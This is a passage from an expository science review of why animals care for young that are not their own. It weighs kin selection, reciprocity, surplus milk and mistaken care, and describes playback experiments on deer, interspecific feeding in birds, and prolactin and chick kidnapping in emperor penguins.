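In all seven cases the squirrels did what the rule predicts, but the calculations are too uncertain to put much weight on this agreement. Two of the adoptions meet the rule's threshold by only 0.0002, far less than the uncertainty in the survival estimates. The calculation also assumes that an orphan without a foster mother is certain to die, although some of these juveniles were within a few weeks of weaning, which happens at 70 days. By the paper's figures, the two females without litters would have gained more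 by adopting two orphans, yet each adopted one, though the researchers could not confirm that a second was still alive. The adoption counts are more reliable evidence. Where a relative was nursing nearby, she adopted in five of seven cases, and where there was none, no squirrel adopted in 27 cases.

Other species follow kinship much less closely. *Allonursing in Wild and Farm Animals* (Mota-Rojas, Marcet-Rius and colleagues, 2021) describes a study of 25 pairs of reindeer mothers and calves in which relatedness did not affect which calves the females let suckle, over 5,176 successful attempts. It also reports that differences in relatedness account for only about 10% of the variation in how much helpers feed the young in cooperatively breeding birds and mammals. The evidence from chimpanzees is mixed. *‘Adoption’ by Maternal Siblings in Wild Chimpanzees* (Hobaiter, Schel and colleagues, 2014)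 describes orphans in a Ugandan community whose brothers and sisters adopted them. But *Infant adoptions in wild bonnet macaques (Macaca radiata)* (Anand, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2022) reports that among chimpanzees in the Taï forest of Ivory Coast, the adopter was unrelated in seven of the 12 cases where researchers knew the relationship.

The squirrels also do not seem to recognise kinship in the pup itself. In earlier experiments, researchers had moved pups between nests, and the foster pups grew as fast as the female's own. Gorrell and colleagues suspect that a female knew the orphan's mother before the mother died and treats the pup accordingly, though they had not tested this. If they are right, acquaintance with a neighbour guides the care, but the care still reaches relatives reliably enough for selection to favour it.

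### Returns to the carer

Reciprocity would explain allonursing even between unrelated mothers. A mother who feeds a neighbour's young loses milk, but her own young gain it when the neighbour feeds them. She benefits only if she mainly nurses the young of mothers who nurse hers, so nursing should balance out between pairs of mothers. It apparently did among the reindeer, in the same study that found no effect of relatedness, but a study of water buffalo found no sign of such balance. Mota-Rojas and colleagues note that reciprocity is difficult for fur seals and sea lions, because a mother leaves her pup on land while she feeds at sea and cannot know which female nursed it.

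Reciprocity is even harder to apply to adoption, because the orphan's mother is usually dead, so the orphan would have to return the help years later. The Taï researchers proposed that a male chimpanzee who adopts a male infant may be raising a future ally. They could not explain the adoption of female infants this way and attributed it to altruism, so reciprocity accounts for at best some of the adoptions they saw.

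A young female might also care for another's infant to learn how to raise her own. If so, inexperienced females should do most of the caring, and their own later young should do better for it. Researchers usually check only whether the carers are inexperienced, which mistaken care would also predict. Among Steller sea lions, eight first-time mothers spent a median of 359 seconds on pups that were not theirs, against 30 seconds for eight experienced mothers, who drove such pups off unless they were asleep. The first-time mothers may have been practising or, as the researchers thought, may simply have been bad at telling pups apart. Anand and colleagues watched subadult female macaques carry orphans on and off for weeks. This looks like practice, but kinship or a simple attraction to infants could lead to the same behaviour. Distinguishing these explanations would require following the carers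 until they had young of their own and comparing them with females who had never carried an infant.

Group augmentation is the idea that carers gain from living in larger groups. A larger group can spot predators sooner, and a youngster may grow up to be a helper itself. The carer can gain this way even if the young one is unrelated, but only if it survives and stays. This can be tested in meerkats, small mongooses of southern Africa that live in groups of about 15. One dominant pair produces over 80% of the pups, and the other adults help to raise them. Some subordinate females also nurse them. In *No apparent benefits of allonursing for recipient offspring and mothers*, MacLeod, McGhee and Clutton-Brock compared 58 litters that received this extra nursing with 62 that did not. Pups in the litters that received it were no more likely to reach independence at three months. The extra milk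 therefore does not seem to make meerkat groups larger, though babysitting and feeding might.

Carers might instead gain goodwill. Female tufted capuchins prefer to nurse the infants of dominant females, possibly in exchange for tolerance at feeding sites. Subordinate meerkats that nurse have often just returned after the dominant female drove them out, so they seem to nurse in exchange for being allowed to stay. But this would imply that dominant females punish subordinates who don't help, and MacLeod and colleagues know of no evidence that they do.

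Males may benefit from caring for infants by gaining chances to mate. Male macaques that carry infants spend more time near the mothers and may mate with them later. If this is why they provide care, they should lose interest once the mother is gone. One of the orphans that Anand and colleagues followed in southern India is slight evidence against this. He was three and a half months old when his mother, the highest-ranking female in her group, disappeared. The next day the group's top male was carrying him and letting him feed alongside. The researchers had no information on kinship, so the male may have been the infant's father, in which case kinship could explain the care. This orphan was the only one of the five adopted infants to survive.

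### Surplus milk and low costs

The remaining theory proposes a modest benefit to the mother, who gets rid of surplus milk by letting another infant drink it. She may make more milk than her own young will drink, and unused milk can cause pain and inflammation and weigh her down when she runs or flies. If this theory is right, the females that nurse others' young should be those that have lost young or have small litters. Evening bats and lions fit this prediction. So do meerkats, among which the subordinate females most likely to nurse are those that have recently lost a litter. *The neuroendocrine function of allosuckling* proposes a variation in which the female benefits more from the sucking than from the relief, because sucking keeps up her level of prolactin, a hormone that her own young may not stimulate enough.

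A female with surplus milk loses little by nursing another's young (allonursing), and comparisons across species suggest that this matters a good deal. In *A comparative analysis of non-offspring nursing*, Packer, Lewis and Pusey (1992) collected information on 100 mammal species from published work and a questionnaire to field researchers. Allonursing was more common in captivity and, in the wild, in species with larger litters. Among species that bear one young at a time, it was associated with "milk theft", in which an infant sneaks a drink from a female who isn't its mother, and was more common where mothers go on nursing after losing their young. Among species that bear litters, it was not associated with milk theft and was most common in small groups.

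MacLeod and Lukas found that litters predicted allonursing while relatedness did not, which matters here because small groups are often families and kinship might otherwise explain that last result. Average relatedness was 0.42 in cooperative breeders and 0.17 in other group-living species. If kinship separated nursing species from the rest, cooperative breeders should allonurse much more often. Yet only 29% of 24 cooperative breeders did, against 45% of 83 others, a difference that could be due to chance. One possible reason MacLeod and Lukas mention is that their cooperative groups had fewer than two adult females on average, so there was often nobody available to nurse another's young. The burden of nursing may also matter, since the cooperative breeders that allonursed were mostly carnivores, which may give birth when food is briefly plentiful.

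Litter size, however, is only an indirect measure of the burden on the carer. In *Low costs of allonursing in meerkats*, MacLeod and Clutton-Brock measured this burden directly. Meerkats at their site in the Kalahari step onto electronic scales for a little water or boiled egg, and nursing females are easy to identify because sand sticks to their damp nipples. Pups suckle mostly at night, underground, so the researchers compared each female's weight in the evening with her weight the next morning.

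| Female | Average loss overnight | Average change over the nursing period |
|---|---|---|
| Dominant mother | 59.0 g | Not compared |
| Subordinate that nursed | 31.9 g | −1.4 g |
| Subordinate that did not nurse | 29.6 g | +20.1 g |

Overnight, the nurses lost only slightly more weight than females that did not nurse, and the difference could be chance. Over the whole period they missed out on a gain of about 21 grams, roughly 3% of their weight. The nurses were older, and younger females put on more weight anyway, but a smaller effect remained once the researchers allowed for age. Nurses also foraged more while they had milk, which may have replaced some of the energy they used to produce it. They did not cut back on guarding, digging or babysitting.

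MacLeod and Clutton-Brock concluded that, because meerkats in a group are close relatives, the benefits probably far outweigh such a low cost. The study of 120 litters makes that hard to accept. The nursed pups survived no better and were no heavier when they first came above ground, and their mothers did not recover faster or conceive again sooner. If B is near zero, rB is near zero however close the kinship. The nurses may have been giving very little milk, since a mother lost about 29 grams more overnight than a female without milk, and a subordinate nurse only about 2 grams more. That would explain both the low cost and the missing benefit. The pups may still have benefited, because the researchers could not weigh them during the first few weeks, when extra milk might have mattered most, and milk from several females may protect against disease in ways that show up later. An observer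 who saw a subordinate meerkat nursing pups would surely have guessed that she was making a sacrifice for them, but it is doubtful that she gave up much or that they gained by it.

### Why mistaken care persists

Unlike the other theories, misdirected care holds that the carer gains nothing, and researchers usually reach this conclusion by elimination. The kangaroo researchers settled on it after finding, besides the lack of kinship, that most foster mothers were experienced and that adoption did not improve the young's survival. The strength of this conclusion depends on how thoroughly researchers have looked for benefits. The theory also predicts that mistakes should be most common where recognition is poor or where checking is more trouble than it is worth.

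It may seem odd that selection would leave such mistakes in place. Suppose that a mother hears an infant cry and can't tell whether it is hers. Let p be the chance that it is hers, L her loss if it is hers and she ignores it, and c the cost of responding, with L and c both in units of surviving offspring. If she ignores the cry, she loses pL on average. If she responds, she pays c whoever is crying. Responding therefore pays when

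pL > c

With the invented values p = 0.1, L = 1 and c = 0.05, a mother who never responds loses ten offspring over 100 cries. One who always responds loses the equivalent of 100 × 0.05 = 5, so she comes out five ahead, although ninety of her hundred responses go to strangers' infants. Someone who counted where her help went might conclude that she was very bad at recognising her young, but a mother who responded to fewer cries without being better at telling which came from her own infants would leave fewer descendants. At p = 0.05, always responding would only break even, and nineteen in twenty responses would go to strangers' infants.

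How much a carer gives up depends on the response. A deer that runs towards a recording of a crying infant uses a little energy and perhaps puts itself at some risk, while a vampire bat that adopts a pup commits herself to months of nursing. If raising an infant meant losing half a future offspring, then on the same terms p would have to be above 0.5 for it to be worthwhile. Under this rule, a quick approach is therefore much easier to justify than an adoption, and a mother should become stricter as the commitment grows.

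She should also check whose infant is crying, if checking is easy. Suppose a check takes no effort and always catches a stranger, but wrongly rejects her own infant with probability e. On each cry it saves her (1 − p)c on average, which is what she would have lost by responding to strangers, and loses her pe(L − c). With the numbers above, it saves 0.045 and loses 0.095e, so it benefits her unless it rejects nearly half of her own young. If instead nine in ten infants who cry near her are hers, the check saves 0.005 and loses 0.855e, so it does harm if it rejects more than about one in 170 of her own. Care that goes mostly to strangers should therefore last only where the carer has no easy way of checking at the time, as when a cry comes from far off. Poor recognition can easily persist where strangers' infants are rare.

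Sheep behave much as this would suggest. Lambs can walk soon after birth and mix in the flock, so a ewe risks feeding the wrong one. She learns her own lamb's smell within hours and turns others away. In southern Chile, researchers watched a female guanaco, a wild relative of the llama, nurse her own calf and another female's at the same time, with the second calf standing behind hers. She looked back and did nothing. The researchers suggested that constantly guarding against other females' calves might be a greater burden than losing the milk, but one female's failure to kick is weak evidence for that.

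### When the young one belongs to another species

Most of these theories cannot explain care when the carer and the young animal are of different species. Relatedness is zero, so the carer cannot benefit by helping kin. Reciprocity needs a partner who will return the favour, and the marmoset's parents were not in the capuchin group. Their absence also rules out most of the social and mating advantage, because a carer could not use the infant to please a dominant mother or court a female. A capuchin could conceivably gain standing by carrying an unusual infant, but nobody has reported this.

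Group augmentation could in principle explain cross-species adoption, because a youngster of another species could keep watch or help drive off predators. But it would have to grow up and be useful, and none of the wild cross-species adoptees described earlier is known to have stayed with its carers as an adult. The carer might also gain practice, since a young female might learn to carry infants by carrying any infant. This partly fits the dolphin, who was a first-time mother, but she already had her own calf to learn on, and the marmoset's second foster mother had raised young before.

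Surplus milk may explain some nursing across species, such as that of a lioness with only two cubs. It can't explain why a capuchin who probably had no milk carried a marmoset about and went back for it. Misdirected care fits all the cases, but partly because it rules out so little. The error-cost rule makes it more specific. A capuchin's ancestors would almost never have found an infant of another species on their backs, so p for a small clinging creature was close to one, and selection had hardly any reason to build a check against marmosets. Because the rule concerns the average over such encounters, individual responses can still be very harmful, as the dolphin's may have been if the adoption led to the loss of her own calf.

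Even if we knew the function of the care, the carer's motive would remain open. A female who sheds surplus milk may be relieving an ache or answering a hungry infant, and the theory fits either motive. The mother in the worked example might respond to a certain pitch of cry, or to anything she perceives as an infant in trouble. If that cry and an infant in trouble nearly always occurred together among her ancestors, both dispositions would have had the same effect on fitness, and selection could not have favored one over the other. A benefit to the carer also doesn't imply that she is calculating it. Natural History's *Meet the Alloparents* points out that shared care of young has evolved many times, in arthropods as well as in birds and mammals, and argues that it does not require a humanlike mind.

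A recent case from Yala National Park in Sri Lanka shows how little theories about benefits to the carer explain what care is directed at. In *A Leopard Cub (Panthera pardus kotiya) Adopted by Kin and Non‐Kin Leopardesses*, Silva, Wattegedera and Piyasena describe two cubs whose mother went missing. Their aunt looked after them for two and a half months, then stopped, and later had cubs of her own. A second female then adopted one of the two. Silva and colleagues suggest that the aunt gained through kinship and through practice at mothering. Neither explanation easily fits the second female, who was not closely related to the cub and already had a young litter to feed. But the cub was motherless both times, and both females may have been responding to the same thing in it.

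## Finding the signals that set off care

We can't tell from the case of the two leopardesses in Yala which feature of the cub they responded to, because they encountered its voice, smell, size and hunger together. To separate these features, researchers have to present one without the others, which is easiest with sound. They can play an infant's cry through a loudspeaker with no infant present, and can use software to change only its pitch.

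### Playback experiments

In a playback experiment, researchers record a call, change one feature, play both versions to an animal and score how strongly it responds to each. If it responds less when only the pitch has changed, it was using pitch, or something that changes along with pitch. Controls help rule out other explanations. The animal might approach any unfamiliar noise, so researchers also play sounds that no infant makes. It might respond to anything at a certain pitch, so they play a plain tone at that pitch. Observers who know that a cry is playing may also overestimate the response, so it helps if whoever scores the video cannot hear the sound.

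A mammal's voice comes from its vocal folds, which open and close many times a second. This rate is the call's fundamental frequency, which listeners hear as pitch. The same vibration produces harmonics, tones at whole-number multiples of that frequency, and the throat and mouth strengthen some of them and weaken others. A baby's cry and a whistle can therefore have the same pitch but sound very different.

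Only some features of a call matter to a listener. The biologist J.-C. Bremond, who studied how a warbler recognises the song of its own species, used the term "rejection marker" for a feature that makes the listener ignore a call if its value is wrong. Experiments on deer have shown that pitch works this way.

### Two species of deer

Susan Lingle, a biologist at the University of Winnipeg, played recordings of fawns in distress to two North American species, mule deer and white-tailed deer. UPI (2007) reports that mule deer mothers ran to the speaker for fawns of either species. They came even when their own fawn was standing next to them, so they can't have mistaken the call for its voice. Mule deer females without fawns came too. White-tailed mothers responded only to fawns of their own species, and only when they could not see their own fawn. Mule deer therefore seemed much less selective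 about which fawns they cared for.

In *Fundamental frequency is key to response of female deer to juvenile distress calls*, Teichroeb, Riede, Lingle and colleagues (2013) tried to explain the difference. They expected white-tailed deer to listen for a feature found only in their own fawns' calls, and mule deer to listen for one shared by the young of many species. They measured the distress calls of newborns from six hoofed species and found that average and maximum pitch distinguished the species best, while the rise and fall of pitch during a call was much the same in all six.

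They then played females fawn calls with altered pitch, from a fifth of the natural value to about double it, and found that their expectation was wrong. Both species used the same rule. Females tolerated a pitch between about 0.6 and 1.4 times the average for fawns of their own species. That average is 964 Hz for mule deer and 546 Hz for white-tailed deer, which gives these ranges:

- mule deer: 0.6 × 964 ≈ 578 Hz to 1.4 × 964 ≈ 1,350 Hz
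- white-tailed deer: 0.6 × 546 ≈ 328 Hz to 1.4 × 546 ≈ 764 Hz

An average mule deer fawn's call, at 964 Hz, is far too high for a white-tailed female to respond to. An average white-tailed fawn's call is at the very bottom of the range that mule deer females respond to, and slightly below it on these rounded figures, but fawns vary and many will fall inside it. The mule deer's range is also wider in absolute terms, at about 770 Hz against 440 Hz, because it is a proportion of a higher number. Teichroeb and colleagues conclude that mule deer only appear less discriminating. Both species have the same rule, set at a higher pitch in mule deer, so judging them by how many strangers' fawns they ran to would wrongly suggest that mule deer have a broader sort of concern.

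### Playing other infants to deer

Lingle and Riede (2014), in *Deer mothers are sensitive to infant distress vocalizations of diverse mammalian species*, extended the method to distress calls of young marmots, fur seals, sea lions, cats, dogs, silver-haired bats and humans, and of several hoofed mammals, including the eland, a large African antelope. According to Science News' *Mama deer respond to the cries of human babies*, a researcher crawled through available cover to place a speaker 100 to 200 metres upwind of a mule deer mother, then withdrew 25 to 50 metres. One or two others watched through binoculars and spotting scopes from at least 500 metres away.

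If a call was outside the pitch range of mule deer fawns, the researchers played it both as recorded and shifted into that range. They shifted it either by multiplying the fundamental frequency by a chosen factor or by overriding the recording's sampling rate, which is like running a tape at the wrong speed. Overriding the sampling rate also shifts every other frequency in the call and changes its length.

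The controls included predator sounds, a band of noise covering roughly the fawns' pitch range, and a meadowlark's song. Lingle and Riede also built an artificial fawn call from measurements of real ones, and a sine wave, a tone without harmonics, at the same average pitch.

They scored each female on an 11-point scale with a maximum of 9. The score depended on whether she retreated, ignored the sound, became alert or approached, how close she came, and whether she stayed for at least ten seconds once within ten metres. They counted scores of 5 to 9 as moderate or strong responses. A female that only looked up and listened scored below 5. The table gives the mule deer's median score for each of the main sounds.

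| Sound | Median response |
|---|---|
| Mule deer fawn | 9 |
| Eland calf at its natural 172 Hz | 2 |
| Eland calf shifted to 916 Hz | 9 |
| Young marmot at its natural pitch | 1.5 |
| Young marmot shifted into the fawns' range | 4 with one method of shifting, 9 with the other |
| Human infant | 6.5 |
| Synthesized fawn call | 9 |
| Sine wave at the pitch of a fawn call | 2 |
| Birdsong shifted into the fawns' range | 1 |

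The two eland scores make the clearest comparison, because the calf and its distress are the same in both. The calf's call, at 172 Hz, is less than a fifth of the average pitch of a mule deer fawn's, and the females barely reacted to it. When the researchers raised it to 916 Hz, the females responded as fully as they did to their own species. Pitch alone was not enough, because the females barely responded to the sine wave and the birdsong, which also had a suitable pitch. The sine wave lasted five seconds, longer than a real call, which may have put some females off, but its lack of harmonics seems the more likely reason. The difference between the two marmot scores also suggests that something besides pitch matters, such as the length of the call or the spread of its harmonics.

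Lingle and Riede then played white-tailed deer the kinds of sound that had attracted mule deer. White-tailed females also approached the calls of other species' infants when the pitch was within their own species' range, which is lower than that of mule deer. So the species that had ignored mule deer fawns came to the cries of unrelated mammals, which one would not expect if it were listening specifically for its own species.

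### Cue and role in the deer experiments

These results can cover the four combinations of cue and role needed to separate the two, if the cue is a fawn-like pitch combined with the structure of a cry.

| | A real infant made the sound in distress | No infant made the sound |
|---|---|---|
| Cue present | Mule deer fawn (9), shifted eland (9), human infant (6.5) | Synthesized fawn call (9) |
| Cue absent | Eland at natural pitch (2), marmot at natural pitch (1.5) | Sine wave (2), shifted birdsong (1) |

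The cue hypothesis fits the results in every condition. A calf in real distress got almost no response when its call was at the wrong pitch, and a synthetic call got a full response.

A defender of role-directed care could reply that the deer had only the sound to go on, since there was no infant at the speaker in any of these trials. A voice at 172 Hz usually belongs to something large, so a female who cared only about helpless young might reasonably conclude that there was none nearby. A good synthetic call might also fool her, just as a person might run towards a recording of a screaming child. On this view, the deer uses pitch as evidence that an infant needs help, and her care is still for the infant.

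The experiment does rule out a stronger claim, that deer recognise distress in any voice. Deciding between the weaker claim and the cue hypothesis would require seeing what the female does after she arrives. A carer who wanted to help an infant should search and then give up, while one who was responding to the sound might stay for as long as it played. Ten seconds within ten metres of the speaker would be consistent with either.

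Another limit is the small number of trials, only two to eight for most of the infant calls. A median from two trials is the midpoint between two deer's scores, so one unusually bold or nervous female could move it by several points. The contrast between 2 and 9 for the eland is large enough to take seriously, especially as the earlier experiments on altered fawn calls support it, but the human infant's 6.5 is much less reliable.

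The distress calls of dog pups were an exception and drew little response from deer even at the right pitch. Perhaps something in a pup's voice acts as a rejection marker. Deer would have reason to be wary of such a voice, since coyotes are close relatives of dogs and hunt fawns, but the trials don't show whether that is why they stayed away.

Approaching a speaker is a much smaller step than adopting an infant, so by the error-cost rule a carer should be less strict about it. She may also be unable to tell infants apart at that distance. Live Science's *Mother Deer Can't Recognize Fawn's Cry* describes playbacks to fallow deer in Switzerland. The fawns know their mother's call, but the mothers can't tell their own fawn's call from another's. Once a female is close, she can use sight and smell, as ewes do. Pitch may therefore determine which infants a deer approaches, and other cues may determine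 which of them she feeds.

### How well a cry indicates distress

Lingle and Riede think that mammals share both the acoustic traits that make an infant's cry effective and the carer's sensitivity to those traits. Infant cries tend to be loud, high and rich in harmonics, with a simple rise and fall, possibly because a very young animal has little control over its vocal folds. Few other things in a deer's surroundings sound like that. A female who runs to any such sound within a certain range of pitch will nearly always find a young mammal in trouble, and the controls show that she runs to little else. The cue therefore tracks infant distress rather well in the wild. It fails mainly when someone plays cries through a loudspeaker or when the infant's pitch is outside that range.

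The same method gave a weaker version of the result in dogs. Root-Gutteridge, Ratcliffe and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of pitch range on dogs’ response to conspecific vs. heterospecific distress cries*, put a speaker in a basket five metres to one side of each dog and covered the opening with a blanket, so that there might have been a baby or puppy inside. They played the cries of human babies, which average about 450 Hz, and of puppies, at about 950 Hz, each at its own pitch and at the other's. Someone who could not hear the sounds scored the videos from 0, for no visible reaction, to 4, for going straight to the basket and investigating it.

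Cries at puppy pitch scored 2.48 on average and cries at baby pitch 1.99. Whether a puppy or a baby made the cry had no detectable effect. This agrees with the deer results, but the difference between pitches was only half a point, and it was not significant when the researchers looked at the babies' cries alone. They also had to discard 15 of their 40 dogs because of distractions and technical problems. At most, the wrong pitch made dogs somewhat less interested, whereas it made most deer stay where they were.

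Root-Gutteridge and colleagues also compared two degrees of need, using cries from babies who had just been vaccinated and milder cries from babies upset about a bath. Parents can tell such cries apart, but the dogs reacted equally to both. The two kinds of cry did not differ significantly in pitch, so a listener relying on pitch could not have distinguished them. But each dog heard only one kind, and with 25 dogs the study could have missed a modestly stronger response to the babies in pain. Cats may be better at telling degrees of need apart. *Female cats, but not males, adjust responsiveness to arousal in the voice of kittens* found that females respond differently to more and less agitated kittens.

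People also make mistakes when they judge distress by pitch. Kelly, Reby and colleagues (2017), in *Adult human perception of distress in the cries of bonobo, chimpanzee and human infants*, asked adults to rate the distress in cries from the three species. The listeners gave high ratings to infant bonobos, which have very high voices, even in only mildly stressful situations. They rated the lower-pitched chimpanzee infants as less distressed. In effect, they judged the apes by a pitch scale that works for human babies but not for these animals.

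Thévenet, Papet and colleagues (2023), in *Crocodile perception of distress in Hominid baby cries*, played 24 cries from bonobo, chimpanzee and human infants to groups of Nile crocodiles at a zoo in Morocco, and counted how many turned or moved towards the speaker. They measured 18 acoustic features of each cry and looked for those that best predicted the response. The crocodiles responded mainly to the spread of energy across frequencies and to roughness in the voice, rather than to the features that guide people, as the researchers had expected. This roughness includes deterministic chaos, a kind of noise produced when vocal folds vibrate irregularly under strain. It increases with an infant's agitation and is probably a more reliable sign of distress than pitch. The crocodiles heard the cries in groups, so some may have copied their neighbours, but many responded too quickly for that to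 be the main explanation.

The crocodiles' skill at detecting distress is not evidence of care. Smithsonian Magazine's *Nile Crocodiles Recognize and React to the Sound of Crying Babies* attributes their approach to hunting, although some females may have responded as mothers, since crocodiles protect their young and come to their cries. A deer and a crocodile that move towards the same speaker would score alike on a measure of approach. Care is the better explanation for the deer because they don't eat infants and they protect fawns, but the playback doesn't show either of these facts.

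The shared structure of cries is probably not all that matters. *Human crying stresses out dogs more than pigs*, from ELTE, a Hungarian university, compares family dogs with miniature pigs raised in similar homes. If a common mammalian way of crying were enough, the two species should have reacted about equally to a crying person, but the dogs reacted more. The researchers had wondered whether selection for cooperation with people explains dogs' sensitivity, and the result fits that idea. Care for the young may therefore depend on both a general mammalian cue and the history of a particular species.

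### Birds that feed other species' young

Birds provide evidence without experiments, since people have often seen wild birds feed the young of other species. Nestlings beg by stretching upwards, opening their beaks wide and calling, and fledglings beg by calling, fluttering their wings and chasing adults. Shy (1982), in *Interspecific Feeding Among Birds*, collected 140 cases from the literature and from ornithologists who answered her requests. The cases involved 65 species that fed others and 71 that received food. In 95 of them, the young were still in the nest. She left out captive birds, brood parasites such as cuckoos, and experiments in which people swapped the eggs.

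Shy sorted the cases by the circumstances that seemed to have caused them. Some cases had more than one, so the counts add up to more than 140.

| Circumstance | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nest of another species close by | 36 | A male pygmy nuthatch fed bluebirds half a metre above his own nest, which then failed |
| Eggs of two species in one nest | 32 | Marsh tits raised four of their own young and two coal tits |
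| Young birds calling | 15 | A tufted titmouse begged and ran towards a woodpecker, which fed it |
| Male whose mate was incubating | 8 | A scarlet tanager fed chipping sparrows before his own eggs hatched |
| Own nest or brood destroyed | 7 | A screech owl brooded young flickers after a researcher took her eggs |
| No mate, or a partner without one | 7 | A house wren that had failed to find a mate fed three grosbeaks until they fledged |
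| Orphaned young | 6 | A wood pewee fed kingbirds for ten days after their parents vanished in a storm |
| None of these | 40 | A female blackbird offered food to any bird that came near |

The 32 cases of mixed broods show that the cue for care can have little to do with the young animal itself. Red-winged blackbirds do not seem to recognise their own young until the chicks are about ten days old. Until then they use the nest as their cue, and a chick in it is almost certain to be theirs. Swallows begin to recognise their young around the time the chicks leave the nest, and from then on they attack strange chicks. Shy notes that it is hard to get birds to feed foreign young except by putting them in the nest.

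Calling clearly matters in some of the other cases. A young downy woodpecker called for food near a male hairy woodpecker at a feeder, and he fed it. A young pied wagtail chased a blackbird, which fed it six or seven times. But Shy infers that a chick's begging usually fails with adults of another species, because the many published studies of nesting birds seldom mention such feeding. She heard of one failure, in which a young yellow warbler begged from a house sparrow and the sparrow pecked it.

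The cases don't fit a simple rule of feeding whoever needs it either. Only six involved orphans, although orphans may be scarcer than broods with parents. Several birds fed young whose parents were alive and objected. An eastern bluebird fought a pair of house wrens to feed their nestlings, and later neglected his own. A pair of Arctic loons fed five spectacled eider ducklings, which can feed themselves from the day they hatch. Need may still have played a part, since hungry chicks call more. Shy suggests that orphaned broods get fed because they are so loud.

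A later count supports the importance of loud calling. In *Interspecific Feeding in Birds*, Harmáčková (2021) collected 186 published cases in 107 species and found that the feeder was mostly a male attracted by the calls of nestlings in a nearby nest. The type of nest did not seem to matter. She warns that most reports are anecdotes and that they come disproportionately from Europe and North America, which have more birdwatchers and more English-language journals.

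Such anecdotes miss many cases, as is apparent from one closely watched population of European blackbirds. *Fieldfare nestlings and fledglings feeding and adoption by the European Blackbird* reports that blackbirds there fed young fieldfares, a related thrush, at one nest and in twelve cases outside it. That is 13 cases from one population and one pair of species, compared with 186 from the whole world. Blackbirds will also feed much less suitable young. *Cross-species feeding*, from the British Trust for Ornithology, includes a blackbird that fed a young jay, although jays raid blackbirds' nests. A begging jay evidently has enough of the right signals for a blackbird to feed it.

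None of this work on birds has the controls of the deer experiments. A nestling that calls loudly is usually also hungry, visible and close, and an observer who happens to see it fed can't vary these one at a time. Researchers could easily place a speaker near a nest and play begging calls of different pitch and loudness to the neighbouring birds. The deer work suggests looking for a range of acceptable pitch set by the listener's own chicks.

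Signals from the young can't account for all of the feeding, though. The ornithologist Alexander Skutch observed that some male birds are so eager to start feeding that they offer food to their own unhatched eggs, which don't beg. The blackbird in the last row of Shy's table had just finished rearing her own young, and for two or three weeks she kept offering food to any bird that came near, including a robin that accepted it.

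## Measuring the carer's hormones, experience and bonds

The blackbird seems to have fed the robin more because she had just reared a brood than because of anything about the robin. An animal's condition can also lead it to ignore or kill young. *Neurobiology of Maternal Behavior in Nonhuman Mammals* (Coria-Avila, Herrera-Covarrubias and colleagues, 2022) reports that one to four days after mating, more than 90% of male mice kill the pups they meet. Between 12 and 50 days after mating, 80–90% of those males look after pups instead. Mouse pregnancy lasts about three weeks, so males become caring at roughly the time when nearby pups might be their own. A male can therefore care for his own pups without recognising them.

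The pups smell and sound much the same to the male on both occasions, so the difference must be in him. Researchers have looked for such differences in the carer's hormones, time spent with young, particular brain cells, and whether the carer's own young are safe.

### Prolactin and kidnapping in emperor penguins

Emperor penguins that have lost an egg or chick often take a chick from another pair. The parent fights back. The kidnapper sometimes wins but rarely keeps the chick. In an interview quoted in *Hormones may lead penguins to kidnapping* (2006), Olivier Chastel, a biologist who studied the behaviour, said kidnappers keep the chick for "a few hours or a week at most". The abandoned chick usually dies of cold or is killed by a predator. Kidnappers are unlikely to be practising parenting, since most have already bred successfully.

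Chastel and his colleagues suspected the hormone prolactin, which promotes parental care in birds. Lowering prolactin makes brooding birds stop incubating, according to *Secretion and Function of Pituitary Prolactin in Evolutionary Perspective*. In most birds, prolactin falls soon after the eggs or chicks are gone. *Uncovering the Sex-Specific Endocrine Responses to Reproduction and Parental Care* reports this drop in males after researchers removed their eggs or nestlings. In emperor penguins, prolactin stays high for weeks or months. A female goes to sea for about two months after laying and has to come back ready to feed a chick she has never met, so her prolactin can't depend on the chick being present. If the chick dies while she is away, she still returns ready to feed one.

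Angelier, Barbraud and colleagues (2006), in *Kidnapping of chicks in emperor penguins*, tested whether prolactin affects kidnapping at a colony in Terre Adélie, Antarctica, in the winter of 1999. They caught 47 penguins whose breeding had failed and painted a number on each bird's chest. They injected 23 with bromocriptine, a drug that suppresses prolactin, and 24 with the same solution without the drug. The two groups had similar weights, sex ratios and prolactin levels beforehand. For a week the researchers scanned the colony for three hours a day and counted a marked bird as a kidnapper if it was touching a chick.

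The researchers saw 7 of the 23 treated birds (30.4%) with a chick at least once, against 13 of the 24 controls (54.2%). On those counts alone, a gap this wide would occur by chance about one time in ten. They relied instead on a statistical model of the daily sightings, which allows for birds that were present but not spotted. The estimated probability that a bird would start kidnapping from one day to the next was 0.77 for controls and about 0.17 for treated birds, 4.5 times lower. The model strongly favoured an effect of the drug, but a daily probability of 0.77 is hard to reconcile with seeing only 54.2% of controls with a chick in a week, unless the scans missed many kidnappings. The exact ratio therefore depends heavily on the model.

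The researchers also did not measure prolactin in the 47 birds after the injections. To check the drug, bromocriptine, they kept two other penguins captive and treated one of them. Over eight days, prolactin fell from 22 to 6.6 nanograms per millilitre in the treated bird and from 24.1 to 20.5 in the other. The same dose had lowered prolactin by 78% in 30 king penguins, so the drug probably worked. But bromocriptine imitates dopamine, which also affects motivation, so it could have made the birds less inclined to kidnap without acting through prolactin. Giving some treated birds prolactin as well would have tested this.

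One further result does point to prolactin. The seven treated birds that still kidnapped had higher prolactin before treatment than the 16 that did not. Angelier and colleagues suggest that kidnapping requires prolactin above some threshold, and that the drug failed to bring the highest birds below it. *A review of the cues used for rejecting foreign eggs* lists a blackbird experiment with broadly consistent results. Females given bromocriptine rejected a foreign egg 75% of the time, compared with 30% for females given a placebo, though the experiment included only 31 birds. Birds with less prolactin seem to be better at recognising foreign eggs, or less willing to sit on whatever is in the nest.

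Failed breeders often kidnap when they notice a chick begging from its parents, so prolactin does not cause kidnapping by itself. It also does not sustain the care that follows. Parents recognize their chick by its voice and refuse to feed others, so Angelier and colleagues think a kidnapper may give up because the chick's voice is unfamiliar. The kidnapper would then be ready to care for a chick but not attached to the one it took. Emperor penguins also commonly feed chicks that are not theirs, but usually do not stay with the same one, according to an unpublished observation in *Biologging of emperor penguins*.

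Pigs allow a more direct comparison of carers, because several sows can hear the same cry at once. Collarini, Capponcelli and colleagues (2023), in *Sows' Responses to Piglets in Distress*, briefly held a piglet until it squealed and filmed ten sows on an Italian farm, with 37 trials for each sow. The sows reacted in 58 of the 370 cases. Nursing sows and less aggressive sows reacted most often. One sow had lost her whole litter the day after giving birth and nursed other sows' piglets for the rest of the study. However, the four sows without milk were seven months old and the six nursing sows were at least a year old, so milk, age and experience varied together.

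### Virgin rats and time spent with pups

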